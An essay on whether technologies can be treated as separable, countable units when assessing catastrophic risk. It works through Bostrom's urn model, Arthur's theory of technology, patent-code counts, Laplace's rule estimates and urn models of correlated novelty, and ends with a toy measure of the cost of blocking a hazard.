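# Whether technologies can be treated as separable units in assessing technological risk

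## The urn model and six questions about separability

Technological risk is the chance that people will be harmed by something they have invented, whether through accident, misuse or the accumulated effects of ordinary use. Most ways of managing it deal with one technology at a time. For example, a regulator approves or refuses a pesticide, or a treaty bans a kind of weapon. This assumes that people can judge how dangerous a single technology is and act on it while leaving most other technology alone. Writers on technological catastrophe disagree about how far that assumption holds. The question matters most in the worst cases, because a society that wants to avoid one ruinous invention would want to know whether it can avoid only that one and, if not, what else it would have to give up.

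The best-known picture of inventions as separate items comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares human creativity to pulling balls out of a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention, and its colour stands for its effect on civilization. White balls are beneficial, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody knows a ball's colour before it comes out, and nobody can put it back afterwards. If the urn contains a black ball and people keep drawing, they will eventually reach it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one so far through luck, since he sees no sign that technology policy has been especially careful or wise.

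Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce, so Bostrom counts nuclear weapons as a grey ball. He imagines instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he couldn't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the idea. A government that believed him might ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories. It would have to close every university physics department, and some of the expelled students would eventually guess the reason. Or it might confiscate glass and batteries, which are everywhere. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic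 version, people lose many of their cities and end up under strict surveillance, without glass or electricity.

Civilization ends in this story when hundreds of people each destroy a city, without any need to coordinate. Bostrom thinks that a large enough population contains those people. The danger therefore depends on both how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. Civilization might not be in danger if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one bulky device of a few kilotons, but it would be if they could use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release.

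### The hypothesis behind the urn

Bostrom first states the vulnerable world hypothesis as the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. He then gives a more precise version that doesn't mention the urn. It says that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point attain "a set of capabilities" that make its devastation "extremely likely", unless by then it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". He uses "semi-anarchic default condition" to mean a world order with three features, all of which he finds in the present one.

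1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch people closely enough, or step in fast enough, to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where over 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, above all when vital security interests are at stake.
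3. Diverse motivations. There are a great many actors, both people and states, with the usual human spread of motives. Plenty of them look after their own money, power or convenience, and a few (the "apocalyptic residual") would destroy civilization even at a high price to themselves.

Bostrom also defines "devastation" as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. He notes that 15 per cent is more than double the share of humanity that died in the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. The threshold for devastation is still lower than that for "destroys" in his definition of a black ball. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, and thinks only that nobody is entitled to much confidence that it is false.

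Bostrom uses "technology" broadly in the urn model. He includes machines and devices, but also scientific ideas, institutional designs, ways of organizing people, ideologies and memes, so a political doctrine could in principle be a black ball. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026), a paper on who should share in the gains from invention, limits the word to reproducible configurations of material resources, knowledge and working infrastructure. A doctrine alone would hardly meet that definition, and neither would a bomb design without the means to build it.

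Bostrom sorts the ways in which a civilization could be vulnerable into four types, each with a scenario.

| Type | Scenario | How devastation comes about | What the definition refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Surprising strangelets": a physics experiment starts a process that turns the planet into a hypothetical form of matter | Responsible people go ahead on a mistaken estimate of the risk | "some technology" |
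| 1 | "Easy nukes" | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual carries it out | "some technology" |
| 2a | "Safe first strike": a nuclear power can disarm its rival by attacking first | A few powerful actors have the means of devastation and an incentive to use them | "some level of technology" |
| 2b | "Worse global warming": emissions heat the planet several times more than they do in reality | Very many actors each have an incentive to do a little damage, and the damage adds up | "some level of technology" |

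Type 0 is the limiting case of type 1, with no ill-intentioned actors. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 involved the same kind of mistake. Scientists had calculated a yield of 6 megatons, assuming that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. It did, and the yield was 15 megatons. In type 2b, the incentives can be small. Bostrom imagines a private action that saves money for whoever takes it but devastates civilization if half the world does so. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent of annual income might be enough to persuade that many people.

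The phrases in the last column of the table differ in meaning. A technology is an item one could hope to find on a list. A level of technology is the state of the whole list at a given time. The "set of capabilities" in the hypothesis itself is a number of things that people are able to do, however many inventions that takes.

The scenarios differ in the same way. "Easy nukes" depends on one discovery. To get a safe first strike, Bostrom starts from two superpowers with large arsenals and then supposes that missile submarines have become easy to track, that warheads are more fragile than real ones and that missile launches are very hard to detect. It's difficult to say which of these would be the black ball. Choosing whichever arrived last would make a ball's colour depend on the order of drawing, which is not how the urn is supposed to work. "Worse global warming" has no candidate, because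 cars and power stations stay as they are while the sensitivity of the climate, the supply of fossil fuel and the price of the alternatives change.

Even so, Bostrom keeps using the ball metaphor. He introduces the safe first strike as another kind of black ball, and later says he defined the hypothesis in terms of "a black-ball technology", which isn't quite how he defined it. Bostrom and van der Merwe go further in the popular version, *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), where they attribute the safe first strike to "some technology" that lets one side destroy the other before it can respond. This turns several separate suppositions into one invention. They also use climate change to illustrate "a third type of black ball".

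The urn model relies more on discrete items than the definition does. A world could satisfy the definition with no black ball in the urn if several capabilities, each tolerable alone, made devastation extremely likely once people had them all. Showing that inventions don't come in neat units therefore undermines the urn model but leaves the hypothesis more or less intact. Bostrom admits that the metaphor has important limitations, and he proposes some repairs partway through the article. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the urn may suit philosophical thought experiments but is a very crude model of the real world. That seems fair, and it matters because the model shapes what people take the remedy to be. If the danger comes in balls, the natural response is to find the black one and leave it in the urn. Ćirković himself recommends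 looking inside and doing exactly that, despite his doubts about the model.

### Six senses of "separable"

Whether anyone could suppress a single technology depends on how separable technologies are. John von Neumann, in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), thought they were far too intertwined for that. But asking whether technologies are "separable" combines at least six questions. Most of the everyday examples below are meant to clarify these questions, not answer them.

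1. Can one count technologies? The urn holds some definite number of balls, and each draw brings out one. A modern car has tens of thousands of parts, as Ćirković mentions in the course of another argument. Asked how many inventions are parked in a garage, one person might answer "one" and another "several hundred", and it isn't obvious that either has made a mistake.

2. Can people develop one technology without developing another? Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that societies may ban leaded petrol or asbestos but certainly don't ban the basic research in the background of such discoveries. Here the dependence runs one way. Leaded petrol needed the chemistry, and the chemistry gets on perfectly well without leaded petrol.

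3. Can somebody possess a technology apart from the skills and materials that go with it? A recipe for sourdough bread fits on a card. A person who has the card and has never baked, and who owns neither flour nor an oven, has something, but it would be odd to say that this person is able to make bread. Under the definition in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* the question hardly comes up, because the materials and the know-how are already part of the technology.

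4. Can one strip a technology of its harmful uses and keep the good ones? A kitchen knife that slices meat will also cut a person. The maker can round off the point, which helps a little and makes the knife a little worse. A medicine bottle with a cap that small children can't open is a happier case, since the adults lose almost nothing.

5. Can one assess the risk of each technology singly and then add up the results? Bleach is a tolerable thing to keep under the sink, and so is a cleaner that contains ammonia, but together they give off a poisonous gas. Combinations can also come out safer than the sum. A candle is less of a danger in a house with a smoke alarm.

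6. Can one judge a technology dangerous apart from the society that has it? The same car is one sort of hazard in a country with driving tests, speed limits and ambulances, and another sort in a country without them.

The last of these is more than a point about road safety. Nielsen writes about "recipes for ruin", by which he means simple, easily executed and nearly ungovernable ways of causing immense destruction. He used to think that the laws of physics, together with a civilization's existing level of technology, settled whether any such recipe exists. He now finds that too simple, because it also depends on contingent facts about the world. Whether a given molecule starts a pandemic, for instance, depends a good deal on what antibodies existing immune systems can make. Bostrom has a case of his own that points the same way, although he doesn't use it for this purpose. The European inventions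 behind ocean travel and the projection of force abroad were, he suggests, something like a black-ball event for the indigenous populations of the Americas and Australia. They were nothing of the kind for the Europeans. (He also writes of "inventions" in the plural and of a single "event", so the counting problem turns up here too.)

The same technology can be separable in one of these senses and not in another. In the "easy nukes" scenario, the bomb is easy to count, since it is one device with three components in a particular arrangement. It is also separable from special skills and scarce materials, so anyone who has the idea can easily build it, which is what makes the scenario so bad. But it is not separable from ordinary science and ordinary goods, because the authorities cannot get rid of it without also getting rid of nuclear physics, or of glass and electricity. Real nuclear weapons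 are closer to the reverse. The idea has been public for decades, yet only nine states had the bomb when Bostrom wrote, partly because treaties help and partly because the idea is of little use without fissile material.

So calling technologies entangled is not very informative unless we specify what they can't be separated from, and an answer to one of the questions is weak evidence about the others. For example, governments could remove lead from car fuel even though there may be no correct number of inventions in a car. Chemists can also develop, patent and sell two cleaning products independently, but the products can still poison someone who mixes them.

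## What counts as one technology

Anyone who wants to count the balls in Bostrom's urn needs a rule for where one technology stops and the next begins. The economist W. Brian Arthur needed such a rule too, to explain how radically new technologies such as radar and the jet engine come about. Arthur (2007), in *The structure of invention*, uses "technology" mainly for a means to fulfil a human purpose. The means can be a device, process or method, such as a diesel engine or a speech-recognition algorithm. He also accepts the word's use for a body of practices and components, such as electronics, and for the whole stock of means that a people has for supplying itself with material goods. His later book, *The Nature of Technology*, quoted in *Defining “Technology”* (2014), describes this stock as the entire collection of devices and engineering practices "available to a culture".

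These senses are easy to confuse. A ban on "nuclear technology", for example, could cover one kind of device or a whole field. Only the first sense divides technology into units anything like balls in an urn. The second gives a few very large units, and the third gives each culture exactly one technology, which is roughly what Bostrom means by a "level of technology".

Even the first sense leaves the count open, because technologies consist of other technologies. Arthur's example is a hydroelectric generator, which has a reservoir, an intake with gates, a pipe, turbines, generators, transformers and an outflow. Each of these is a means to a purpose, which makes it a technology by his definition. The same is true of the turbine's parts, and of their parts, down to something like a rivet, which may have only one component. Arthur thinks this hierarchy can be five or six layers deep. Subsystems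 at different levels also interact, so the hierarchy isn't a strict tree. If a machine has six layers, every part above the bottom layer has five parts of its own, and no two parts are alike, it could be counted as 1 technology or, with all its parts included, as 3,906.

### Function, principle and patent

One way to choose a layer is to sort technologies by function. In the 1930s people detected approaching aircraft by listening for them, and later they used radar. Listening and radar count as one technology under this approach because they serve the same function.

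Arthur prefers to go by working principle, at least when deciding whether a technology is new. He distinguishes a phenomenon, which exists whether or not anyone uses it, from a principle, which is the idea of using it for some purpose. Radar, for example, relies on the phenomenon that metal objects reflect radio waves, and its principle is using those reflections to find aircraft. He considers a technology radically novel if it uses a principle new to its purpose. Radar therefore counts separately from listening for aircraft, and the laser printer from the line printer. James Watt's steam engine doesn't count separately from Thomas Newcomen's, because Watt added a component (a separate condenser) but kept the principle. Arthur admits that in some cases people can argue about how new a principle is.

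The remaining option is to let patent offices or shops decide, and count whatever has its own patent or catalogue entry. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) searched US patents from 1790 to 2010 for countable units of technology. They could count the patents, the codes that examiners use to classify what is new in each patent, or the distinct combinations of codes. They show the difference with five made-up patents. The first has code A, the second and third both have A and B, the fourth has C, D and E, and the fifth has E alone. That makes five patents, five codes and four distinct combinations.

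In the patent record, the numbers of codes, patents and combinations of codes rose together until about 1870. The number of codes then grew much more slowly, while patents and combinations kept climbing, with about six new combinations for every ten new patents. So whether people are still drawing balls as fast as ever depends on whether a ball stands for a code, a patent or a combination. When Youn and colleagues wrote, the classification had about 161,000 codes in 474 broad classes, and either number could be taken as the number of technologies. When the Patent Office introduces a code, it also reclassifies earlier patents that have the newly recognized feature, so the number of technologies counted as existing in 1900 can rise decades later.

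These criteria disagree about real cases as well as made-up ones.

| Case | By function | By working principle | By patent or product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Two: generating power and causing explosions | One: a self-sustaining chain reaction | One for each reactor or bomb design |
| Laser isotope separation | None new: other methods already enriched uranium | One new: using laser light to pick out an isotope | One for each patented process or machine |
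| Gene editing | One: changing DNA at a chosen place | At least two: a protein finds the place, or a strand of RNA does | One for each patented tool, or each edited crop or therapy |

Fission looks like the easiest of the three to count, but the answer depends on what qualifies as a principle. Bostrom notes that Szilard's chain reaction is the basis for both reactors and bombs, which suggests one principle with two functions. Under Arthur's distinction, however, the chain reaction is a phenomenon, and using it to heat water is a different principle from using it to destroy a city. Arthur also allows generic principles that many technologies share, such as reactive propulsion, and a generic principle of nuclear energy would make fission one technology again.

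Functions are no easier to define. Most power reactors produce plutonium in their fuel, whether or not their owners want it. Whether making plutonium is one of their functions depends on what counts as a function. The chapter *Technological Artifacts in Philosophy* distinguishes three approaches to the functions of artefacts. On the first, a function is whatever people make or select the thing for, so a reactor could acquire a new function by changing hands. On the second, it is the capacity that explains why people keep reproducing things of that type. The third, from the philosopher Robert Cummins, is based on what a thing contributes to a larger system. *Produced to Use* sorts artefacts by the plans for using them, and on that view two owners with different plans might have two kinds of reactor, even if the machines were identical.

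A count of published patents would tend to leave out the inventions that most concern Bostrom. He mentions that American defence agencies can bar a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Information about nuclear weapons design is secret by default in the United States, wherever it comes from.

Laser isotope separation enriches uranium, or raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, by using light of a wavelength that affects one isotope more than the other. Bostrom thinks it would be sensible to discourage research on this technique. He then extends his worry to any technology that produces weapons-grade material with less energy or a smaller industrial footprint. He has moved from defining a technology by its working principle to defining it by its function and a standard of performance. A much better centrifuge would meet that standard, but it would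 not be a new technology by function or by Arthur's test of principle, since it would do an old job in an old way. Arthur says of Watt's engine that an improvement can matter more economically than a pure invention. An improvement can presumably also be more dangerous, so someone who counted only inventions could miss the centrifuge.

These two cases also show that the criteria can't be ranked from coarse to fine. Fission is two technologies when classified by function but can count as one when classified by principle. Classifying by principle, however, separates enrichment methods that share a function. Multiplying a count by function by a fixed number therefore won't reliably give the count by principle.

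Some older gene-editing tools use engineered proteins to find the right stretch of DNA, while CRISPR uses a guide strand of RNA. Whether that is a new principle or a better component falls within Arthur's grey areas. Patents do little to settle how to count technologies. Youn and colleagues mention the patent for recombinant DNA, an earlier technique for joining pieces of DNA. Examiners gave it 24 classification codes, 20 of them from the same class. It could count as one technology, as 24, or as somewhere between two and five if one counts by class. Even the 24 codes cover only what was new about the technique and leave out whatever else it needed.

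### Whether the count changes the risk

All this would be a harmless puzzle if the number of balls made no difference to the danger. Harling (2020), in *A toy model for technological existential risk*, tries to estimate the danger from the urn by using Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for predicting repeated events from their record so far. Nobody knows what share of the balls is black, so the rule treats every share as equally likely at the start. After n safe draws, the chance that the next ball is black is 1/(n + 2). If that ball is safe too, the chance for the following one falls to 1/(n + 3), and so on. The chance that the next k draws are all safe is therefore

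(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + k)/(n + k + 1).

Nearly everything cancels, leaving (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). The chance of at least one black ball in the next k draws is one minus this, or k/(n + k + 1).

The derivation in Cut the Knot's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* assumes that each ball is returned to the urn after it is drawn, which Bostrom's urn doesn't allow. But the formula is the same without replacement, provided that every possible number of black balls is equally likely at the start and the urn doesn't run out.

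The choice of unit matters a great deal. Harling takes a black ball to mean extinction and tries four ways of measuring a draw.

| What counts as a draw | Draws so far | Draws in the next century | Chance of a black ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year, since the start of farming | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| A year, over the last 250 years | 250 | 100 | 28% |
| A year of one person's life, since 1750 | 620 billion | 1 trillion | 62% |
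| A billion dollars of GDP, since 1750 | 3.94 million | 37.6 million | 90% |

Harling nevertheless suspects that the answer isn't very sensitive to the unit. He is right about the unit's size, since the last figure would still be about 90 per cent if a draw were ten billion dollars of GDP instead of one billion. But replacing years with dollars does change the answer, because it changes the ratio of future draws to past ones. When n and k are large, the chance is roughly k/(n + k), which depends only on that ratio. The next century has a hundredth as many draws as the past in the first row of the table, and almost ten times as many in the last.

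Dividing inventions into smaller units barely changes the estimated risk if past and future inventions are divided alike, but raises it sharply if only future ones are. Suppose people have made 100 safe draws and expect to make 100 more. The chance of a black ball among the new draws is 100/201, or 49.8 per cent. If every invention, past and future, is divided into ten, there are 1,000 draws on each side and the chance is 50.0 per cent. If only the future inventions are divided, leaving 100 past draws and 1,000 to come, the chance rises to 90.8 per cent, though nothing about the world has changed. This mistake would be easy to make, since people tend to remember the past in large units, such as "the steam engine", and could well forecast the future in much smaller ones, such as patents.

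Even when units are divided consistently, the size of the units affects the risk estimate somewhat if there are only a few of them. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists in a region that has had no earthquakes for a decade. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 33 per cent chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 48 per cent. The answer approaches 50 per cent as the trials get shorter. The seismologists disagree because they started from different assumptions, perhaps without noticing. Before looking at any records, the first in effect gave a quiet decade a one in two chance, and the second gave it one in eleven.

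Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that doesn't depend on the size of the unit. If an event hasn't happened for a time T, the chance that it happens in the next t is t/(T + t). This resolves the seismologists' disagreement, but it doesn't determine whether to measure invention in years or in dollars. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* proposes choosing a plausible starting risk and converting it to whatever unit is in use. For example, a starting risk of 1 in 50 a year becomes about 1 in 600 a month.

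People who drop Laplace's rule and give each ball a fixed risk need the same conversion. Suppose each new technology has a 0.1 per cent chance of being a black ball, independently of the others. The chance of at least one black ball is 9.5 per cent among 100 balls and 63.2 per cent among 1,000. If the 1,000 are further inventions of the same kind, the higher figure is correct. If they are the original 100, each cut into tenths, the risk per ball has to fall to about 0.01 per cent, which brings the total back to 9.5 per cent. The choice of unit is therefore harmless only if people use the same unit for past and future technologies and rescale the risk per unit. They can do this when they cut every invention into the same number of pieces. It's much harder when they switch from counting functions to counting principles, because that divides some technologies and merges others.

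The percentages wouldn't be good estimates even with an agreed unit. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that the rule typically exaggerates the chance of unprecedented events. Applied year by year, it would have given a 50 per cent chance of nuclear war in 1950, and the same chance that the Gherkin, a London skyscraper, would collapse in its first year. Zabell's *The Rule of Succession* (1989) names John Venn and John Maynard Keynes among those who ridiculed the rule. In a comment on Harling's post, Nuño Sempere says he would give some probability to there being no black balls at all. Laplace's rule gives this possibility no weight, so it makes a black ball practically certain if the drawing goes on long enough.

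Harling doesn't want anyone to take the model too literally, and he draws the more modest conclusion that a safe record is weak evidence of future safety if much more technological progress lies ahead than behind. That seems reasonable and doesn't require a precise count, but it does require some measure on which the next century contains more progress than the past, and his own first two rows don't provide one.

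### Vague boundaries

A category can be useful even if its boundaries are vague. The number of mountains in Scotland depends on how deep a dip has to be before two summits count as two mountains, but this doesn't cause hillwalkers any trouble. Arthur makes a similar point about penicillin in *What is Technology and How Does it Evolve?*. Many earlier techniques went into producing it, and he says that which ones count as its parents is "to some degree a matter of taste", but he doesn't think this affects his claim that every technology has parents. Historians of technology go further and, according to *Definitions of “Technology”*, have refused for years to define the word at all, much as historians of art don't try to define "art". Lawson (2008), in *An Ontology of Technology*, reports a similar attitude in the constructivist literature, which generally regards such definitions as pointless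 or dangerous.

This reply is good but limited. Historians can write about the steam engine without knowing how many technologies there have been, but applying Laplace's rule to the urn requires that number. Vagueness does little harm to claims about particular cases. Bostrom can advise physicists not to work on laser isotope separation as long as they can usually recognize such work, even if a few projects are borderline. People can also judge one technology more dangerous than another without settling how many others there are. But the reply doesn't justify Harling's percentages, or any other estimate that multiplies a risk per invention by a number of inventions.

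The claim that the urn contains at least one black ball doesn't require a total, but it still depends on what counts as one technology. In the "easy nukes" scenario, people had glass, metal and batteries long before Szilard discovered that they could be combined into a nuclear weapon. Somebody who counted only components would find no black ball there, because the danger comes from their arrangement. Most people would count the arrangement as an invention, and it fits Arthur's definition of a technology as a means to a purpose. But they would then have to count harmless arrangements of old parts as inventions too, including all those already drawn from the urn.

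## Whether inventions can be developed one without another

If a dangerous invention is a new arrangement of old parts, people may have to give up some of those parts to avoid it. The simple version of Bostrom's urn metaphor leaves this problem out because each ball comes out by itself. To make the metaphor more realistic, he suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colour and connecting some of them with elastic bands, so that pulling on one drags several others along. He also suggests making the urn "highly tubular", since people must develop certain technologies before they can reach others, and replacing the single hand with a crowd of prospectors who reach in at once, hoping for wealth, fame and citations.

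These changes affect what people must do to avoid drawing a black ball. If elastic bands connect the balls, people might pull out a black one while reaching for another. In a narrow tube, they could stop before reaching the black ball, but they would lose all the balls behind it. In a crowd, no one can keep a ball in the urn just by choosing not to draw it themselves.

Dependence between technologies usually runs one way, as leaded petrol depended on chemistry, so an elastic band, which pulls equally in both directions, isn't quite the right picture. Bostrom's example of the tube is also slightly off. He says that we are unlikely to find a society that uses both jet planes and flint axes, but a society with jet planes could make flint axes and just has no use for them. The order matters to a society that has only the axes, because it can't yet build jet planes.

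### Combinations of existing parts

The patent records that Youn and colleagues studied give some idea of how common such links are. Examiners gave at least two classification codes to 77 per cent of the US patents granted between 1790 and 2010. Nearly half of all patents had a single code in the nineteenth century, but only about 12 per cent did by the time of the study. New codes had become rare, so most inventors must have been combining things that already existed. For example, the polymerase chain reaction, a method for copying DNA, requires fine control of heating and cooling, which involves computers, and a way to isolate short fragments of DNA, which draws on chemical engineering. Preventing this one invention by holding back the technologies it depends on would have interfered with many other uses of them.

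The links also cross between fields. Before 1930, about half of the patents with several codes had codes from only one broad class. That share fell to about 30 per cent in the decades after the Second World War, and had returned to about half when Youn and colleagues wrote. The other half combined technologies from different classes, so a restriction on one class would often have affected inventors in another.

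These figures are an imperfect measure of dependence. They leave out a lot, because the codes don't cover everything an invention uses and patent law limits each patent to a single invention, so companies can patent the components of a jet engine but not the engine. The figures can also overstate dependence, because an inventor who used two things together may not have needed both, just as a cook who used butter in a cake might have been able to use oil.

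Combining existing parts into a working invention can also be difficult. Robert Fulton is often credited with the steamboat, but according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1957) no part of his boat was original with him. John Fitch had built a considerably faster steamboat some seventeen years earlier, so the parts had existed for some time. *The Steamboat Inventors* (2022) explains that builders had to design the hull, engine, transmission and propulsion together so that each part worked smoothly with the others. Many steamboats sank under the weight of their machinery, and a much more compact engine would have needed high-pressure steam, which raised technical problems that took decades to solve. A lot of the work of combining the parts was presumably useful only to people who wanted steamboats.

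### Simultaneous invention

Fulton and Fitch had several rivals, which is common in the history of invention. For a 1922 paper, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for discoveries that people had made in parallel between 1420 and 1901, and found 148 (Kelly, *What Technology Wants*, 2010). Five people claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have applied electricity to the railway independently. Ogburn and Thomas asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

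According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, an invention is inevitable if its preconditions are in place, and it doesn't depend on any single inventor, although nobody can know about it in advance. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* adds that, besides the accumulated knowledge and tools, an appreciable number of investigators must be paying attention to the problem. This second condition leaves a society some choice, because it can decide what to pay people to work on even if it can't easily forget what it knows about, say, electric motors.

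The list is weaker evidence for inevitability than its length suggests. Some of the entries are close in time, such as the centrifugal pump, which three people invented around 1850, but Ogburn and Thomas also include Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which he presented in 1865 and three other scientists arrived at in 1900. A 35-year gap would be very valuable to anyone trying to keep a black ball in the urn. A list of repeated inventions also can't show how many inventions nobody made despite having everything they needed, and those cases leave few letters or notebooks behind.

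The list does support the more modest claim that stopping one inventor is rarely enough. Suppose that 20 laboratories each have an independent 10 per cent chance of making a dangerous discovery in the next decade. The chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If half the laboratories agree to stop, the chance is still about 65 per cent.

Several inventors can depend on the same route, however. All six claimants to the electric railway needed a railway and an electric motor, so none of them could have succeeded without electric motors. Better evidence of separate routes comes from cases in which people get the same result by different means. There is more than one way to enrich uranium or edit genes, and an atomic bomb can be made with either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. To stop a technology from being developed, a society needs only one obstacle if everyone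 is on the same route and nobody can get around it, but it needs an obstacle on each route if there are several.

### An urn that fills as people draw

*The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2014) describes a mathematical model, an urn in which one discovery leads to others, whereas Bostrom gives no such model for his elastic bands. The paper starts from Pólya's urn, a much older model in which somebody draws a ball and puts it back along with more balls of the same colour. In the paper's version, a colour stands for a particular word, song, idea or invention, not a level of danger. Putting a ball back means that people can use the thing again, not that they un-invent it.

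The urn begins with N₀ balls, all of different colours, and each turn then works as follows.

1. Somebody draws a ball at random and records its colour.
2. They put the ball back with ρ extra balls of the same colour. This is reinforcement, which makes things that people already use more likely to come up again.
3. If the colour has never come out before, they also add ν + 1 balls, each of a colour that is new to the urn. This is triggering. If the colour has come out before, they add no new colours.

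For example, the urn could start with one red, one blue and one green ball, with ρ = 2 and ν = 1, so that each novelty adds two new colours.

| Draw | Balls now in the urn | Colours not yet drawn | Chance that the next draw is a novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Red, for the first time; yellow and purple go in | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Red again | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| Yellow, for the first time; two more colours go in | 13 | 5 | 38% |

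Novelties become rarer even though the supply of undrawn colours grows, because the repeated colours pile up faster. It isn't hard to work out how much rarer. Let D be the number of different colours that have come out in N draws. Each novelty removes one colour from the undrawn ones and adds ν + 1, so the urn holds N₀ + νD undrawn balls. In total it holds N₀ + ρN + (ν + 1)D balls. If reinforcement is stronger than triggering (ν is less than ρ), D eventually becomes small compared with N, and the chance of a novelty is close to νD/ρN. An increase of 1 per cent in the number of draws then raises the number of colours seen by about ν/ρ per cent, which means that

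D grows in proportion to N^(ν/ρ).

Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013) give this formula in a preprint of the paper. They also show that if triggering is stronger than reinforcement, D grows in direct proportion to N. In the illustration the exponent is ½, so a hundred times as many draws produce about ten times as many colours.

*Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) contrasts this with an earlier urn devised by Hoppe, where new colours also appear but one novelty does not help bring about another. The number of colours in Hoppe's urn grows only logarithmically, so each hundredfold increase in the number of draws adds roughly the same number of new colours. Researchers can look for the difference between the two urns in records of what people actually do.

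Tria and colleagues looked at words in texts, songs played on Last.fm, edits to Wikipedia, and the tags that users of a bookmarking site gave to web pages. In all four cases the number of different items grew roughly as a power of the total number, with an exponent below 1, as it does in the urn with triggering when reinforcement is stronger than triggering. Related items also came in clusters, and shuffling the records at random weakened the clustering. To reproduce the clusters, the researchers needed a second version of the model, in which a draw makes related colours more likely to come next. *Waves of novelties in the expansion into the adjacent possible* (Monechi, Ruiz-Serrano and colleagues, 2017) reports similar patterns in several systems, including online repositories of computer code, which are closer to technology than songs are.

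This is decent evidence that novelties tend to come in groups, but weaker evidence about what makes an invention possible. Someone who plays a song by an unfamiliar writer may then play another by the same writer. The first song made the second more likely, but the listener could have started with the second because it already existed. By contrast, an engineer couldn't have developed the electric railway before the electric motor. Tria and colleagues distinguish things that are new to one person from things that are new to the world. Two of their data sets included things that were new to the world, such as new Wikipedia pages and new tags, and showed the same patterns. But inventing a new tag doesn't require any particular earlier tag. The researchers also say that they treat the recombination of existing material as a black box.

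### What is possible and what is within reach

The urn with triggering is useful here mainly because it separates what people could make next, given what they already have, from everything that the laws of nature allow anyone to make. Bostrom's urn does not separate the two. Tria and colleagues call what people could make next the "adjacent possible", a term from the biologist Stuart Kauffman for whatever is one step away from what exists. Their example is sharing videos on the internet, which was impossible when connections ran at 14.4 kilobits per second. The laws of nature allowed it, but it was more than one step away.

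Inventors have tried only a small part of the possible combinations of technologies. The 161,000 codes in the American patent system could form about 13 billion pairs and nearly 700 trillion triples, though Youn and colleagues point out that many of the untried combinations would be useless, such as a toothbrush that makes espresso. Inventors also do not choose combinations at random, since about 40 per cent of new patents reuse one already on record, which would almost never happen by chance.

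Bostrom's argument that people will eventually reach a black ball if they keep drawing works best for an urn with fixed contents. In the urn with triggering, as *The dynamics of higher-order novelties* (2023) points out, the process of drawing shapes what is in the urn. A black ball that isn't there at the start goes in only when somebody draws the ball that triggers it. Until then, nobody can draw it, however many other balls they draw.

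Once a black ball has entered the urn, people will draw it sooner or later, though possibly much later. In the illustration, a black ball that entered after 1,000 draws would have about an even chance of still being in the urn after 4,000, because most draws would repeat familiar colours. People who learned of the danger would do much better to avoid triggering the ball's entry than to rely on not drawing it afterwards.

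That advice is simple because every new colour in the model has exactly one trigger. Real inventions usually need several things at once, and people can often find a substitute for one of them. The model also assigns no value to the colours that people would miss by leaving a trigger alone. To work out what people would lose by avoiding a hazard, one needs to know what the hazard requires and what else requires the same things.

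### What it costs to block a hazard

A hypothetical case shows how much this can matter. A society expects its research to bring five equally valuable benefits and one hazard. Two of the benefits need technology A, two need technology B, and the fifth needs neither. A and B are enabling technologies, meaning they are needed to develop others. Anyone who has either one can develop the hazard.

If the society blocks only A, it loses 40 per cent of the benefits and is no safer, because people can still reach the hazard through B. If it blocks both, it is safe but loses 80 per cent of the benefits. If the hazard also requires a last step that has no other use, the society can block only that step and lose none of the benefits.

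Entanglement is therefore a matter of degree. A natural measure is the share of benefits that people lose at the cheapest effective block, where a block is any set of technologies that they give up, and an effective block is one that closes every route to the hazard. If L(S) is the value of the benefits lost by blocking the set S, and B is the value of all the benefits together, then

entanglement = the smallest value of L(S)/B among all effective blocks S.

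The result depends on how the requirements fit together.

| What the hazard needs | Cheapest effective block | Benefits lost |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Both A and B | 80% |
| Both A and B | Either A or B | 40% |
| A or B, and a last step that the fifth benefit also needs | The last step | 20% |
| A or B, and a last step with no other use | The last step | 0% |

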